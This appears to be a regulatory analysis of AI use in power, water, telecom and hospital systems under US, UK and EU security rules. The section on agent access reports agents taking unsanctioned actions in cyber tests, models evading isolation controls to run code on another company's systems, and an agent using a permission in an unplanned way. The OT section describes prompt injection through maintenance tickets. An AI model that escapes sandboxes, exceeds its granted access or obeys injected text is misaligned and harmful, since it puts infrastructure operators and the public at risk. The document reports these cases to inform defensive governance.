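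These audits covered only several companies, so they are weak evidence of how often utilities get this wrong, but better evidence of what auditors will ask. The lessons do not create a new standard. FERC staff treated AI access as covered by existing requirements, so a utility cannot put off the question until NERC writes a rule about AI. NERC's 2027 monitoring plan also keeps BCSI among its priorities, under a broader security heading, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan*.

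### An engineer wants help with relay settings

A protective relay measures the current on a power line and opens a breaker when it detects a fault. Relays have to act in the right order, so that a fault on one line does not black out a whole district. An engineer might plan to upload the settings files for 40 relays at a 345-kilovolt substation, along with the substation's network diagram, so that a cloud model can check the settings.

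Which rules apply depends first on the substation's rating. If the substation is rated low, the BCSI rules do not apply. If it is rated medium, CIP-011 applies, but the access rules in CIP-004 apply only if the substation has an outside network connection. We assume here that it is rated medium and has a connection, so both apply.

Next, the utility has to decide whether the files are BCSI. NERC's definition covers information about a control system if someone could use it to gain unauthorised access or pose a security threat. Crowell & Moring's *FERC Urges Improvements to CIP Internal Controls* explains that the definition excludes single items that are harmless alone, such as a device name or an IP address without context. The network diagram is clearly BCSI because it puts the addresses in context and shows which device leads to which.

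Relay settings are harder to classify. A list of trip thresholds would not let anyone log in, but an intruder who already had access could use it to choose a change that leaves a line unprotected. I expect two careful utilities to disagree about whether the thresholds alone are BCSI. The full file exported from a modern relay is best treated as BCSI, because it often also includes the relay's network address and the services it has switched on.

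The diagram may also belong to a separate legal category, critical energy/electric infrastructure information (CEII), which FERC has protected since shortly after the September 2001 attacks. ISO New England (2026), the region's grid operator, joined a petition in June to strengthen that protection. If the utility got part of the diagram from FERC or a grid operator under a confidentiality agreement, the agreement may forbid the upload even if the CIP standards allow it.

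The utility then has to work out who gains access. CIP-004-7 counts an individual who can both obtain and use BCSI, and it regulates "provisioned access", meaning access that results from specific actions such as creating an account or handing over an encryption key. Texas RE's *Access Management for BES Cyber System Information* reproduces the wording. Applied to this upload, it gives different answers for different parties:

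- The engineer has access and presumably had approval already.
- Colleagues have access if they can open the conversation or search the files in a shared workspace, and each of them needs approval.
- The developer's staff may have access if they can read stored prompts, as Anthropic's approved reviewers sometimes can.
- The model does not count, because it is not an individual.

It is unclear whether CIP-004 applies to the developer's reviewers. A utility could argue that it never gave them an account or a key, so their access is not "provisioned" and the standard does not apply to them. Even if an auditor accepted that argument, CIP-011 would still require the utility to protect the information. Either zero data retention or storage encrypted with the utility's own keys removes most of the problem. Encrypted text must still be readable while the model processes it, but the developer's staff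 do not normally see requests at that point.

If the utility goes ahead, its file for an auditor should contain:

- the decision that the documents are BCSI, and the written method behind it
- an approval for each person with access, with the reason that person needs it
- the developer's terms on retention, staff access and deletion, and the account settings on the day of the upload
- a review of those approvals at least every 15 months
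- proof that anyone who left the company lost access by the end of the next calendar day

This takes a few hours the first time and much less afterwards. The engineer could avoid most of this work by leaving out the network diagram, deleting the addresses and renaming the relays "A1" to "A40". Checking whether relays trip in the right order requires thresholds and an electrical layout, and the network diagram adds little. Alternatively, the utility could run an open-weight model on its own server, so that no outsider receives anything.

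### When the supplier changes the model

CIP-010 requires a utility to keep a baseline of the operating system, installed software, open network ports and security patches on each high- or medium-impact system. Before changing any of these, the utility must approve the change and consider which security controls it could affect. Afterwards, it must check that those controls still work.

A cloud model can change without altering any of these items. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* lists several ways this can happen: a supplier turns on a feature in a product the utility approved two years ago, an employee connects an approved tool to new data, or an updated model gives an operator different advice. These changes may not go through the utility's change process. For example, Claude Fable 5 returned in July with a filter that diverted some harmless requests to an older model,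 and a utility's baseline would not have shown the difference.

This hardly matters for a tool that drafts reports, but it matters more for one that ranks alarms for control room staff. If an update makes that tool slightly more likely to rank a failing transformer tenth, staff will see no error message and will look at the transformer later.

Ampyx Cyber proposes that a utility should reconsider its approval of an AI tool after changes such as a new model version, wider permissions, newly connected data or the removal of a human sign-off. For a new version, the utility would keep the model's exact identifier, the date, the release notes and its own test results. The utility can only record changes it knows about, so it needs a contract that requires the supplier to give notice, or a fixed version of the model that the supplier will not replace without warning. It could also run the same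 50 old cases through the tool every week and investigate when the answers shift, which can reveal changes the supplier didn't announce.

Updates can also affect a system's impact rating. In their 2026 audits, FERC staff found two arrangements in which one outside company monitored and controlled generation for several operators. Each operator rated its own systems low, but together the systems met the criteria for medium. FERC did not connect this finding to AI, but Ampyx Cyber does. For example, if an AI service only monitors 20 wind farms of 80 megawatts each, and an update then lets it adjust their output from one centre, it controls 1,600 megawatts. That is above the 1,500-megawatt threshold for a medium-impact control centre, but an owner looking only at its own farm would not see that the total had crossed it.

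### Whether an agent may hold access

CIP-004 assumes that the holder of access is a person. A utility cannot check an AI agent's criminal record, and the threat of prosecution or dismissal does not deter it. If an agent works through an engineer's account, the logs may also record its actions as the engineer's, even if the engineer never saw them.

One response is that agents should never have access to BCSI or to the systems it describes. Two incidents reported this summer give that view some support, because they show that an agent can cross a boundary its operators thought was secure. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 cyber testing runs. In July, OpenAI's models got around isolation controls during internal tests and ran code on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ampyx Cyber cites both incidents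 and notes that neither involved a utility. Both also happened during hacking tests, so the 10-in-122 rate is a poor guide to how often an agent that sorts maintenance records would misbehave.

The other response is to adapt the existing rules. Ampyx Cyber leans this way, arguing that utilities can govern agents with the people and controls they already have. Programs have had access to utilities' systems for decades. Backup software, for example, can read every file on a server, and utilities manage it through service accounts, which are logins that belong to a program. An agent could have its own account, a named employee responsible for it, and only the permissions its task requires. Removing an agent's access is in some ways easier than removing a person's, since an agent has no badge to return. But the utility has to keep track of its agents, and it can easily forget one set up by someone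 who has since left the company.

Backup software does the same thing every night, so a utility can judge its permissions by what it is for. The utility should judge an AI agent's permissions by the worst thing they allow, because an agent may use a permission in a way nobody planned, as Claude did in the simulated water plant when its first tool failed. Reviewing permissions every 15 months is reasonable for an engineer but too slow for an agent whose model may change several times between reviews.

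A total ban seems too broad to me. It would stop an agent from searching a substation's control code for vulnerabilities, which is one of the best reasons for a utility to have a frontier model. The risk of letting an agent read BCSI is mainly disclosure, and the methods in the relay example reduce it. Letting an agent change a high- or medium-impact system is different, and a utility would lose little today by refusing to allow it.

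### NERC's roadmap and the problem of speed

NERC's nonbinding *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026), published in January, assesses the current standards against emerging risks and sets a direction for improving them. According to Buchanan (2026), in *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap*, NERC considered cloud services and AI among those risks. NERC compiled a risk register and then looked for changes to the standards that would reduce the remaining risks. Georgoulis, in *CIP Roadmap*, reports that low-impact systems make up a growing share of what the grid depends on. That makes the lack of BCSI rules for those sites more concerning.

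NERC is exploring a "100-series" of CIP standards that would run in parallel with the current ones and better suit cloud and outside providers. It was still only a proposal in April. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) predicts that the new series would affect audits and supplier contracts. If adopted, it could remove the main obstacle to running regulated systems, along with AI tools, in the cloud.

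It is doubtful that any of this will arrive in time. Soo Jin Kim, a NERC vice president, told the American Public Power Association that the industry's operating environment is changing faster than NERC develops standards. For example, NERC started the project behind the virtualization standards in 2016, and FERC approved them ten years later. For low-impact sites, NERC finished its review in October 2022, FERC approved CIP-003-11 in March 2026, and utilities will have to comply in about 2029. By comparison, Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in under eight months.

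The slow pace of standards-setting has some benefits, because utilities cannot rebuild their controls every time a developer releases a model. CIP-004-7 mentions no model, so FERC staff could still apply it to Copilot, whereas a rule written in 2024 about that year's models would be useless by now. The provisions that most need revision assume that the user is human or that a system changes only when its owner changes it. NERC could revise them without predicting what the next models will do. In the meantime, FERC staff can publish new audit lessons every year, and a utility can require notice of model changes in its next contract.

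## What rules bind water, telecom and healthcare providers, in the United States and Europe?

Water utilities, phone carriers and hospitals in the United States have no equivalent of NERC's grid standards, which specify controls and are backed by regular audits. Federal law requires larger water utilities to assess their own risks and lets carriers decide most of their network security for themselves. Hospitals must protect patient data, but the requirement doesn't cover equipment that holds no such data. The European Union has one security directive that covers all three sectors and power. Hardly any of these rules mention AI, so operators have to work out how duties written for ordinary software apply to a model.

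### American water utilities

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates drinking water, and most states enforce its rules. The main federal security duty comes from America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 and applies to community water systems, which serve the same homes all year. According to EPA's *Risk and Resilience Assessment and Emergency Response Plan Requirements* (2019), a community water system that serves more than 3,300 people must assess its risks and write an emergency response plan.

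A water utility's assessment must cover computers and automated controls as well as physical assets. The utility carries out the assessment, certifies to the EPA that it has finished, and reviews it every five years, but does not send the EPA the assessment itself. EPA's *America's Water Infrastructure Act* states that the agency does not prescribe a standard for the work. The certification therefore does not show whether a utility tested its pump controllers or only filled in a checklist.

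Most water systems are too small for even this duty to apply. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) counts nearly 49,500 community systems and reports that 81% of them serve 3,300 people or fewer. Assessments and plans are voluntary for these roughly 40,000 systems. The usual argument for exempting them is that they supply only 7% of the people on community systems. The EPA told about 9,930 systems that they had to certify in the 2025–2026 round, according to *EPA Accepting Certifications for AWIA Section 2013 2025-2026 Submission Cycle* from WaterISAC, the water industry's centre for sharing threat information.

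An AI model that helps to run a treatment plant is an automated system, so it belongs in the assessment. But a utility that certified its assessment in June 2026 has until 2031 to complete its next review. If it connected a model to its pumps in 2027, federal law would allow it to wait four years before documenting the risk.

In a 2024 enforcement notice cited by the Congressional Research Service, the EPA said that over 70% of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 violated basic requirements of this law. The EPA chose which systems to inspect, so the rate for all utilities may be lower. The agency's inspector general separately examined 1,062 systems that each serve at least 50,000 people and found critical or high-risk vulnerabilities at 97 of them, which serve about 26.6 million people in total.

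In March 2023 the EPA told states to check the security of operational technology (OT) during sanitary surveys, the on-site inspections that states carry out every three years. Opponents sued, arguing that the agency had skipped the required procedure and exceeded its powers, and the EPA withdrew the instruction that October. State inspectors therefore have no federal duty to check whether a water plant's pump controls are open to the internet.

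Attackers used such openings to hit at least 30 water systems in 12 states by 10 August 2026, according to Willson (2026), in *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*. In Braham, Minnesota, they shut down the controls of the treatment plant and well, and officials asked residents to save water for several hours. A former CISA official told Willson that the attackers had exploited failures of basic controls that the industry has known about for decades. Braham has fewer than 2,000 people, which is below the 3,300-person threshold, so the 2018 law did not require it to check for such failures.

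### What a water utility can show an AI developer

Most water utilities can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access with what they already have. A utility that has its own testers and wants Red Team Access will probably lack the certificate or auditor's report that would support its application. Software companies often have a SOC 2 report because customers demand one before signing a contract. Households cannot choose another water company, so nobody demands one from a utility, and the cost of an audit is hard to justify to a town council.

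The utility could instead rely on the sector rules that already bind it. Anthropic would then also require a registry listing, which the utility can supply because every public water system has a federal identification number. But the utility's only evidence that it followed the rules is its own certification. A developer that wanted better evidence could ask who carried out the assessment, whether that person tested the control system, and what the utility fixed afterwards.

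State law requires more of a few utilities. New Jersey's Water Quality Accountability Act requires water systems with more than 500 connections to run a cybersecurity programme if their controls connect to the internet.

### Bills that would strengthen the water rules

Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 7 August. The bill would bring much more outside checking, according to the *Summary of Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (2026) from Schiff's office. The EPA would set baseline security standards that vary with a system's size and risk. It would inspect a representative sample of systems each year and could order corrective action where systems fell short. The bill would also authorise $300 million each for drinking water and wastewater systems, and would require publicly owned systems to report cyber incidents.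 Schiff's office says an existing federal reporting law exempts them from doing so.

The main alternative is a House bill, H.R. 2594, which would create an independent organisation to write minimum requirements under EPA oversight, similar to the arrangement for the power grid. The American Water Works Association (AWWA) asked Congress to consider it. Engineers who run water plants would help write the rules, which should make them more practical but would also give the industry more influence over how strict they are.

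The Congressional Research Service notes that an attack on a transmission line can black out several states, so every power company has an interest in its neighbours' security. Water systems are mostly separate, and an attack on one usually affects only one community. This weakens the case for applying the grid's rules in full to water, though some single water systems serve millions of people. The Service also warns that requiring utilities to send their assessments to a central body would create a collection of vulnerabilities worth stealing. Using AI to search for vulnerabilities would make that collection more detailed.

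A third bill mostly offers money. A Senate committee unanimously approved it in July, according to WaterISAC's *Senate Committee Advances WRDA 2026 with New Cybersecurity Provisions for Water Systems* (2026). Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs that committee, told Willson that utilities lack capacity and need more resources. That is probably true of the smallest utilities, but changing a default password costs almost nothing, and a grant does not ensure that anyone checks whether a utility has done so. None of the three bills had become law by late August.

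### American telecom carriers after Salt Typhoon

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates American carriers. In September 2024 the public learned that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese state, had infiltrated at least eight US communications companies, as the FCC (2025) recounts in its November order. The group was spying and collected information about Americans' calls.

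In January 2025 the FCC ruled that the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) already required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access or interception, according to TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted Order on Reconsideration Rescinding the CALEA Declaratory Ruling* (2025). CALEA is a 1994 statute that makes carriers build their networks so that police with a court order can tap a line. The ruling suggested that a carrier could break the law by failing to adopt certain security practices. An accompanying proposal would have required carriers to write cybersecurity plans and certify them every year.

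Three industry associations asked the FCC to reconsider. On 20 November 2025, under new leadership, it rescinded the ruling and withdrew the proposal. The FCC said the ruling had misread CALEA. The statute's security clause deals with interceptions inside a carrier's switching premises, which is a narrow basis for a duty that covers an entire network. In a press release the same day, the FCC (2025) also said carriers had shown they were better protected after months of work with the agency. GRC Report's *FCC Backs Away from Earlier Cybersecurity Mandate* lists the carriers' voluntary steps, including faster patching, tighter access controls, fewer outbound connections and more searching for intruders.

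Gomez (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, objected that the attack had shown how little incentive companies have to fix such weaknesses. The FCC's legal argument is fairly strong, but its practical argument is weaker. Carriers made these improvements while a binding rule was in force or pending, and while they were under public scrutiny during a national scandal. Without annual certification, customers cannot tell which carriers have kept up the work, and a carrier that needs to cut costs can stop unnoticed.

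Carriers must still protect records of whom their customers call, report large outages, and keep equipment from certain Chinese companies out of their networks. These rules affect AI tools only indirectly. An engineer who pastes call records into a chatbot may break the rules on customer records. If an AI agent's faulty command takes down a region's mobile service, the carrier has to report the outage, as it would if a person had typed the command. But a carrier can connect a frontier model to its network without telling the FCC or testing the model to any federal standard.

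### The UK's telecom security law

The United Kingdom has kept a binding law, the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, which requires providers of public networks and services to identify security risks, reduce them and prepare for attacks. Regulations made in 2022 set out specific duties, and a government code of practice describes how larger providers can meet them. The telecom regulator, Ofcom, can demand information and fine a provider up to 10% of its turnover. The largest companies had to act first, and some of the code's deadlines run to March 2028.

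The regulations do not mention AI, but several of them affect it:

- **Testing.** Providers must test their networks with the techniques a real attacker might use, and must try to keep the method secret from the staff who would respond. A frontier model could help with this, but the testers would probably need a higher access tier, such as Anthropic's Red Team Access or OpenAI's Daybreak Red.
- **Patching.** Providers must install fixes within a period that suits the severity of the risk. If a model finds 300 flaws in a month, the provider has 300 decisions to justify to Ofcom as fixes become available.
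- **Monitoring tools.** Providers must not keep tools that analyse live traffic in China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or let anyone reach them from there. If a tool is in another foreign country, they must manage the added risk. A British carrier whose AI agent reads traffic from an American data centre has to account for that.

The rule on monitoring tools concerns where the tool runs, regardless of who trained the model. A carrier could comply while running a Chinese open-weight model on a server in Leeds, though it would still have to consider the risk under its separate duty to manage suppliers.

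If a British carrier uses an AI model to find flaws in its router software, Ofcom can require it to show which flaws it fixed and how long that took. The FCC has no general security rule under which it could require the same information from an American carrier that found the same flaws, unless a flaw leads to an outage or a leak of customer records.

### American hospitals and HIPAA

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) through its Office for Civil Rights. HIPAA's Security Rule covers hospitals, health insurers and the companies that handle electronic patient data for them. It requires them to analyse their risks, control and log access to records, train staff, and keep backups and an emergency plan. Some controls, including encryption, are "addressable", so a hospital can use a reasonable alternative if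 it documents why.

The HIPAA Security Rule protects patient data and the systems that hold it. It does not directly cover the ventilation controls in an operating theatre, which hold no patient data, even though a fault there could injure someone. An AI agent that adjusts the ventilation could therefore face fewer HIPAA duties than a chatbot that drafts discharge letters.

HHS runs occasional rounds of audits but mostly investigates after a breach or a complaint. In June, HHS (2026) announced a settlement with the employee health plans of the retailer Spencer Gifts after a ransomware investigation. HHS does not recognise any private certificate as proof of compliance. It publishes voluntary security goals for healthcare. When it sets penalties, a 2021 law requires it to consider whether an organisation has followed recognised security practices for a year.

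In January 2025 HHS proposed a much stricter Security Rule. It would have removed the "addressable" option in nearly all cases and required multi-factor login, encryption and network separation. Hospitals would have had to scan for vulnerabilities every six months, hire penetration testers every year and install critical patches within 15 days of release. In the accompanying explanation, HHS also told hospitals to include AI tools in their risk analysis.

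HHS has removed that rule from its current agenda, and it will not arrive before July 2027, according to *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) by the EHR Association, a group of companies that make health record software. The association complains that the proposal would require encryption to match "prevailing cryptographic standards" without saying whose standards. Such vague wording leaves room for argument after a breach, though a named standard could be out of date within a few years.

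On 19 November 2026, HHS published a final HIPAA rule that is easy to confuse with the stalled one. It amends the separate Privacy Rule, mainly to strengthen patients' access to their records and help those who care for them share information (Hellman, 2026, *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*). It does not change hospitals' basic security duties.

### The business associate agreement

Under HIPAA, a company that handles patient data on a hospital's behalf is a business associate. This includes an AI developer that processes the data on its own servers. The hospital must have a business associate agreement with the company before sharing any patient data with it. Zero data retention probably does not remove the need for an agreement, because the developer still receives the data briefly. Under HHS guidance, a cloud company is a business associate even if it stores only encrypted patient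 records and has no key.

The agreement must define what the developer may do with the data. It must also require the developer to protect the data, report breaches, bind its subcontractors to the same terms, and, if feasible, return or destroy the data when the agreement ends. HIPAA then applies to the developer directly, so HHS can penalise the developer as well as the hospital.

For most purposes other than treatment, a hospital with a signed agreement may still disclose only the minimum data that the task needs. The agreement also does not cover the quality of the model, so a hospital that wants to know how often the model misreads a drug dose has to test that itself.

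### A hospital scans its records system

A hypothetical hospital in Ohio wrote its own records system 20 years ago and still maintains it. Its security team wants a frontier model to search the code for vulnerabilities. One folder of test files contains 4,000 real patient records that nobody on the current team knows about. A programmer copied them from the live system in 2017 to track down a billing fault.

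If the team uploads everything, it discloses 4,000 patients' records to the AI developer. With a business associate agreement in place, the hospital can argue that security testing is a permitted purpose, but it would struggle to argue that the model needed the patients' diagnoses to find a flaw in the login page.

Without an agreement, the disclosure would be unauthorised, and HIPAA presumes that an unauthorised disclosure is a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that the data was compromised. Because the breach would affect more than 500 people, the hospital would have to notify the patients, HHS and probably the local news media within 60 days of discovering it.

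The hospital could end up in this position even after signing Anthropic's agreement, which excludes Claude Code, the tool a programmer would most naturally use for this job. The team has to check that the agreement covers the specific product as well as the company.

It can avoid most of the problem with a few days' preparation:

1. Search the code on the hospital's own computers for birth dates, record numbers and similar patterns. Real data also turns up in logs, screenshots, database backups and programmers' comments.
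2. Replace the real patients with invented ones. Changing the names is not enough, because HIPAA's simplest test for anonymous data requires the removal of 18 kinds of identifier, including most dates and small geographic areas.
3. Give the model a fresh copy of the code without its version history. Programmers' tools keep old versions of deleted files, and an agent could open them.
4. Test suspected flaws on a system that holds only invented patients. Otherwise, the proof that an attacker could read a record would contain a real record.
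5. Add the model to the hospital's risk analysis, and note which files it received.

If the team skips these steps and finds the folder a week after the scan, it should ask the developer to delete the files and confirm whether any employee opened them. A log showing that nobody did would help the hospital argue that the probability of compromise was low. That argument is harder to make if the scan triggered the developer's misuse filters, because Anthropic may keep flagged sessions for up to two years.

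Most hospitals buy their records software from a vendor that holds the source code, so the vendor would run the scan. The files it scans may also include patient records, because hospitals often send it real ones when they report a fault. As the hospital's business associate, the vendor would need its own agreement with the AI developer before uploading those records. A hospital in the European Union would need a data processing contract under the General Data Protection Regulation, and would generally have 72 hours to report a breach to its data protection authority.

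### The European Union's NIS2 Directive

The EU's main security law for operators is NIS2, a 2022 directive that covers energy, drinking water, wastewater, healthcare, telecom and other sectors. It generally applies to organisations with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in annual turnover and assets, but it covers telecom providers of any size. A village water cooperative is usually exempt, just as small American water systems are exempt from the federal assessment.

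Under NIS2, most big hospitals and water companies are "essential entities", the category for larger and more important organisations. National authorities can inspect them and order security audits at any time. Medium-sized hospitals and water companies are usually "important entities", which the authorities check only when they have signs of a problem. NIS2 is a directive, which takes effect through national laws, so a company that operates in several countries has to read each country's law. Governments had until October 2024 to pass these laws, but in May 2025 the European Commission was still pursuing 19 that were late.

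**Supplier security.** The directive requires an operator to consider the weaknesses of each direct supplier and the quality of its security practices. An AI developer that receives an operator's source code is a direct supplier, so the operator should know how the developer stores the code and who can read it. The directive also requires plans for continuing to operate after a disruption. If a Dutch water company had relied on Mythos 5 to investigate intrusions, its plan should have covered an event like the June suspension.

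**Incident reporting.** An operator must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month after that notification. Suppose a Belgian water company learns at 2 a.m. on Saturday that an intruder has used its AI agent's login to stop several pumps. The warning is due by 2 a.m. on Sunday and the notification by 2 a.m. on Tuesday. The company will need that weekend to have access to the agent's activity records, so it should find out in advance whether it or the developer holds them. An ordinary vulnerability that a model finds in a code search does not trigger these deadlines unless someone has used it to cause a significant incident.

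In the EU, an operator's management must approve and oversee its security measures and take training, and member countries must make it possible to hold managers liable for failures. The maximum fine for essential entities must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. As a last resort, the authorities can have a chief executive temporarily barred from managing the company. A board that lets engineers connect an AI model to the control room should therefore keep a record of what it approved. No American rule for water, telecom or healthcare puts comparable pressure on individual managers.

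NIS2 places no specific duties on users of AI. Its introductory text encourages governments to promote AI that helps detect and prevent attacks. The directive also requires operators to handle vulnerabilities in the systems they develop and maintain, and searching their own code with a frontier model is one way to do that.

### The AI Act's critical infrastructure category

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements for permitted systems on those it classes as high-risk. These include AI used as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The requirements were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027.

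The category is narrower than its name suggests. The Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026, and McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* sets out the three conditions that an AI system must meet under them:

- The system's intended use is as a safety component.
- That use concerns the operation of one of the listed kinds of infrastructure.
- The organisation that uses it is a "critical entity", one that a national government has designated under a separate EU law on resilience.

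Under the third condition, the same pressure sensor could be high-risk at a large city's water company and unregulated at a small town's. Telecom networks can count as critical digital infrastructure, but healthcare is not on the list. Hospitals' AI is more likely to qualify as high-risk by being part of a medical device, and the rules for high-risk AI in medical devices start on 2 August 2028.

Under the draft, a safety component must directly protect the infrastructure against physical harm. The table lists some of the Commission's examples, as McCann FitzGerald reports them.

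| AI system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a water pressure monitoring system | Yes |
| Detection of anomalies in grid data, to monitor load, stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Fire alarm control in a cloud computing centre | Yes |
| Forecasts of electricity demand, with separate safety functions | No |
| Forecasts of load on a digital network | No |
| Cybersecurity monitoring of an energy grid's networks | No |

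**A tool that only scans code for vulnerabilities is not high-risk under the AI Act.** The Act's introductory text excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, and the draft guidelines do the same. A water company could therefore use Claude to search its pump control software for vulnerabilities in 2028 without meeting the high-risk requirements.

The word "solely" will be a problem for tools that do more than cybersecurity. Suppose a product monitors a substation's data and warns staff about both intruders and overloads. The intruder warnings are cybersecurity, but the overload warnings closely resemble the Commission's example of monitoring grid stability, so the product as a whole would probably be high-risk.

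A scanner that also installs its own fixes might count as a safety component, even though its purpose is security. The July regulation applies that term to AI systems whose failure would endanger health and safety, and a bad fix could stop the chlorine pumps. Parliament and the Council adopted this wording after the Commission had published its draft guidelines, so the final guidelines may treat such tools differently. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

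A vendor that builds AI into a product covered by EU safety law must apply a separate test. Open Legal Blog Archive (2026) notes that the draft identifies AI used for cybersecurity as potentially within the scope of that test. An operator that buys a ready-made machine containing AI should ask the manufacturer which rules it followed.

When a system is high-risk, its provider must manage its risks, document it, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The operator must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. An operator can also become the provider, for instance by turning a general-purpose chatbot into a controller for its valves. The July regulation then requires the original provider to supply documents and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not for high-risk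 use. AI developers have an obvious reason to include this restriction in their terms, and a utility that ignored it would have to prove the system's safety largely by itself.

Systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. This gives private operators some reason to install a system early and then leave it alone, which is a poor incentive because the software needs regular updates. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed, which could affect the many European water services that local governments run.

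### The sectors compared

The table shows the position in early December 2026, with the power grid included for comparison.

| Sector | Mandatory baseline | Who audits | Is AI mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US power | NERC's CIP standards, for the bulk grid | Regional bodies and FERC | Not in the standards, but in FERC staff's 2026 audit lessons |
| US water | Risk assessment and emergency plan, for systems serving more than 3,300 people | Utilities certify themselves; the EPA inspects some | No |
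| US telecom | No general security standard; rules on customer records, outages and banned equipment | No routine security audit; the FCC can investigate breaches of its rules | No |
| UK telecom | Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 and the 2022 regulations | Ofcom | No |
| US healthcare | HIPAA Security Rule, for electronic patient data | HHS, mostly after a breach or complaint | Not in the current rule, but in the explanation of the stalled proposal |
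| EU power, water, telecom and healthcare | NIS2, through national laws | National authorities | Only as a technology to encourage for defence |
| EU power, water and digital infrastructure, from 2 December 2027 | AI Act's high-risk requirements, for safety components at designated critical entities | National market surveillance authorities | Yes |

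## How closely may AI be connected to the equipment that runs the plant?

Most sector rules leave operators to decide what an AI model may see and do inside a plant. The most detailed advice on this is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA and ASD's ACSC, Australia's cyber security agency, wrote it with seven other bodies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The NSA (2025) announced it on 3 December 2025, four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

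The principles are voluntary and do not override existing law. The agencies are fairly comfortable with AI that analyzes plant data from outside the control network and advises staff. They are cautious about AI that operates equipment, and they come close to ruling out language models for safety decisions.

### The four principles

The document covers machine learning, large language models and agents. In it, "safety" always means protection from physical harm, such as a chemical release, while "security" means the protection of information and computers. The agencies ask operators to do four things:

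1. **Understand AI.** Operators should learn how it fails, train their staff, and agree with suppliers who is responsible for what over the system's lifetime.
2. **Consider whether to use it in operational technology (OT).** They should compare AI with established technology, find out who would see the plant's data, and check that old equipment can work with the new system.
3. **Set up governance and testing.** Senior managers, engineers and security staff should all take part, and testing should begin away from the live plant.
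4. **Build in oversight and failsafes.** Staff should monitor the AI, and the plant should be able to run without it.

An operator could save the most trouble by asking whether the plant needs AI at all, because many control tasks already have a conventional solution that engineers understand. The agencies illustrate the decision with a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Before buying anything, the company sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and limits data collection to 80% of its network's bandwidth.

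The only risk listed in that example is replacing parts too early. A missed failure would be worse, since staff who trust the forecast may inspect the generator less often. An operator that copies the template should add missed failures to the listed risks.

### The Purdue model

The Purdue model sorts an operator's computers into levels by how close they are to the physical process. The table combines the agencies' description with examples from a water plant.

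| Level | What it contains | At a water plant | AI uses the agencies list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors and machinery that touch the process | Chlorine sensor, dosing pump | Source of data for models |
| 1: Local controllers | Small industrial computers that run one process | Controller that sets the dosing pump's speed | Small predictive models that spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
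| 2: Local supervision | Screens and software for watching and adjusting a process | Control room display for one treatment line | Early signs of faulty equipment |
| 3: Site-wide supervision | Systems for the whole site, including the historian, a database of past readings | Several years of flow and chlorine readings | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to staff |
| 4 and 5: Business networks | Office and company-wide systems | Work orders, email, billing | Language models and agents that improve workflows; analysis of exported plant data |

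According to the agencies, operators typically use predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. A predictive model might use a pump's vibration and temperature to estimate the chance that a bearing will fail. Engineers can test it across most of the readings the pump could produce. A language model can accept and produce any text, so engineers can test only a tiny share of what it might do.

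The levels classify equipment by what it does, so they may not show how it is connected. For example, a level 0 sensor with built-in AI may connect directly to its manufacturer's cloud. The agencies note that some OT devices now include AI that may need an internet connection. An operator therefore needs a map of its actual connections, including any that a vendor installed.

### What could go wrong

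One of the ten risks the agencies list is model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate because conditions no longer match its training data. For example, a water plant might train a model on ten years of river water data and then start blending in groundwater. The model would keep producing forecasts that look confident, even though its training data didn't include that mixture.

Attackers may also manipulate a model so that it gives wrong results or bypasses a safety process. One method is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text the model will read. If an agent reads maintenance tickets, anyone who can write a ticket may be able to influence the agent.

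False alarms are a more ordinary problem. Suppose a model checks each of 200 pumps every hour and raises a false alarm in one check out of 1,000. It would make 4,800 checks a day and raise about five false alarms. If one of the 200 pumps fails each month, staff would see more than 140 false alarms for each real failure and would probably stop responding quickly. The agencies therefore tell operators to compare how often a system raises false alarms with how often real faults occur.

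If a model works well, staff may forget how to run the plant without it. The agencies suggest training staff to check the model's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the feel of a vibrating machine.

### Language models and safety decisions

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Their main reason is that a model can invent a plausible but false answer. They add that developers usually build randomness into language models, so the same question can produce different answers, and that it is often hard to trace how a model reached its answer.

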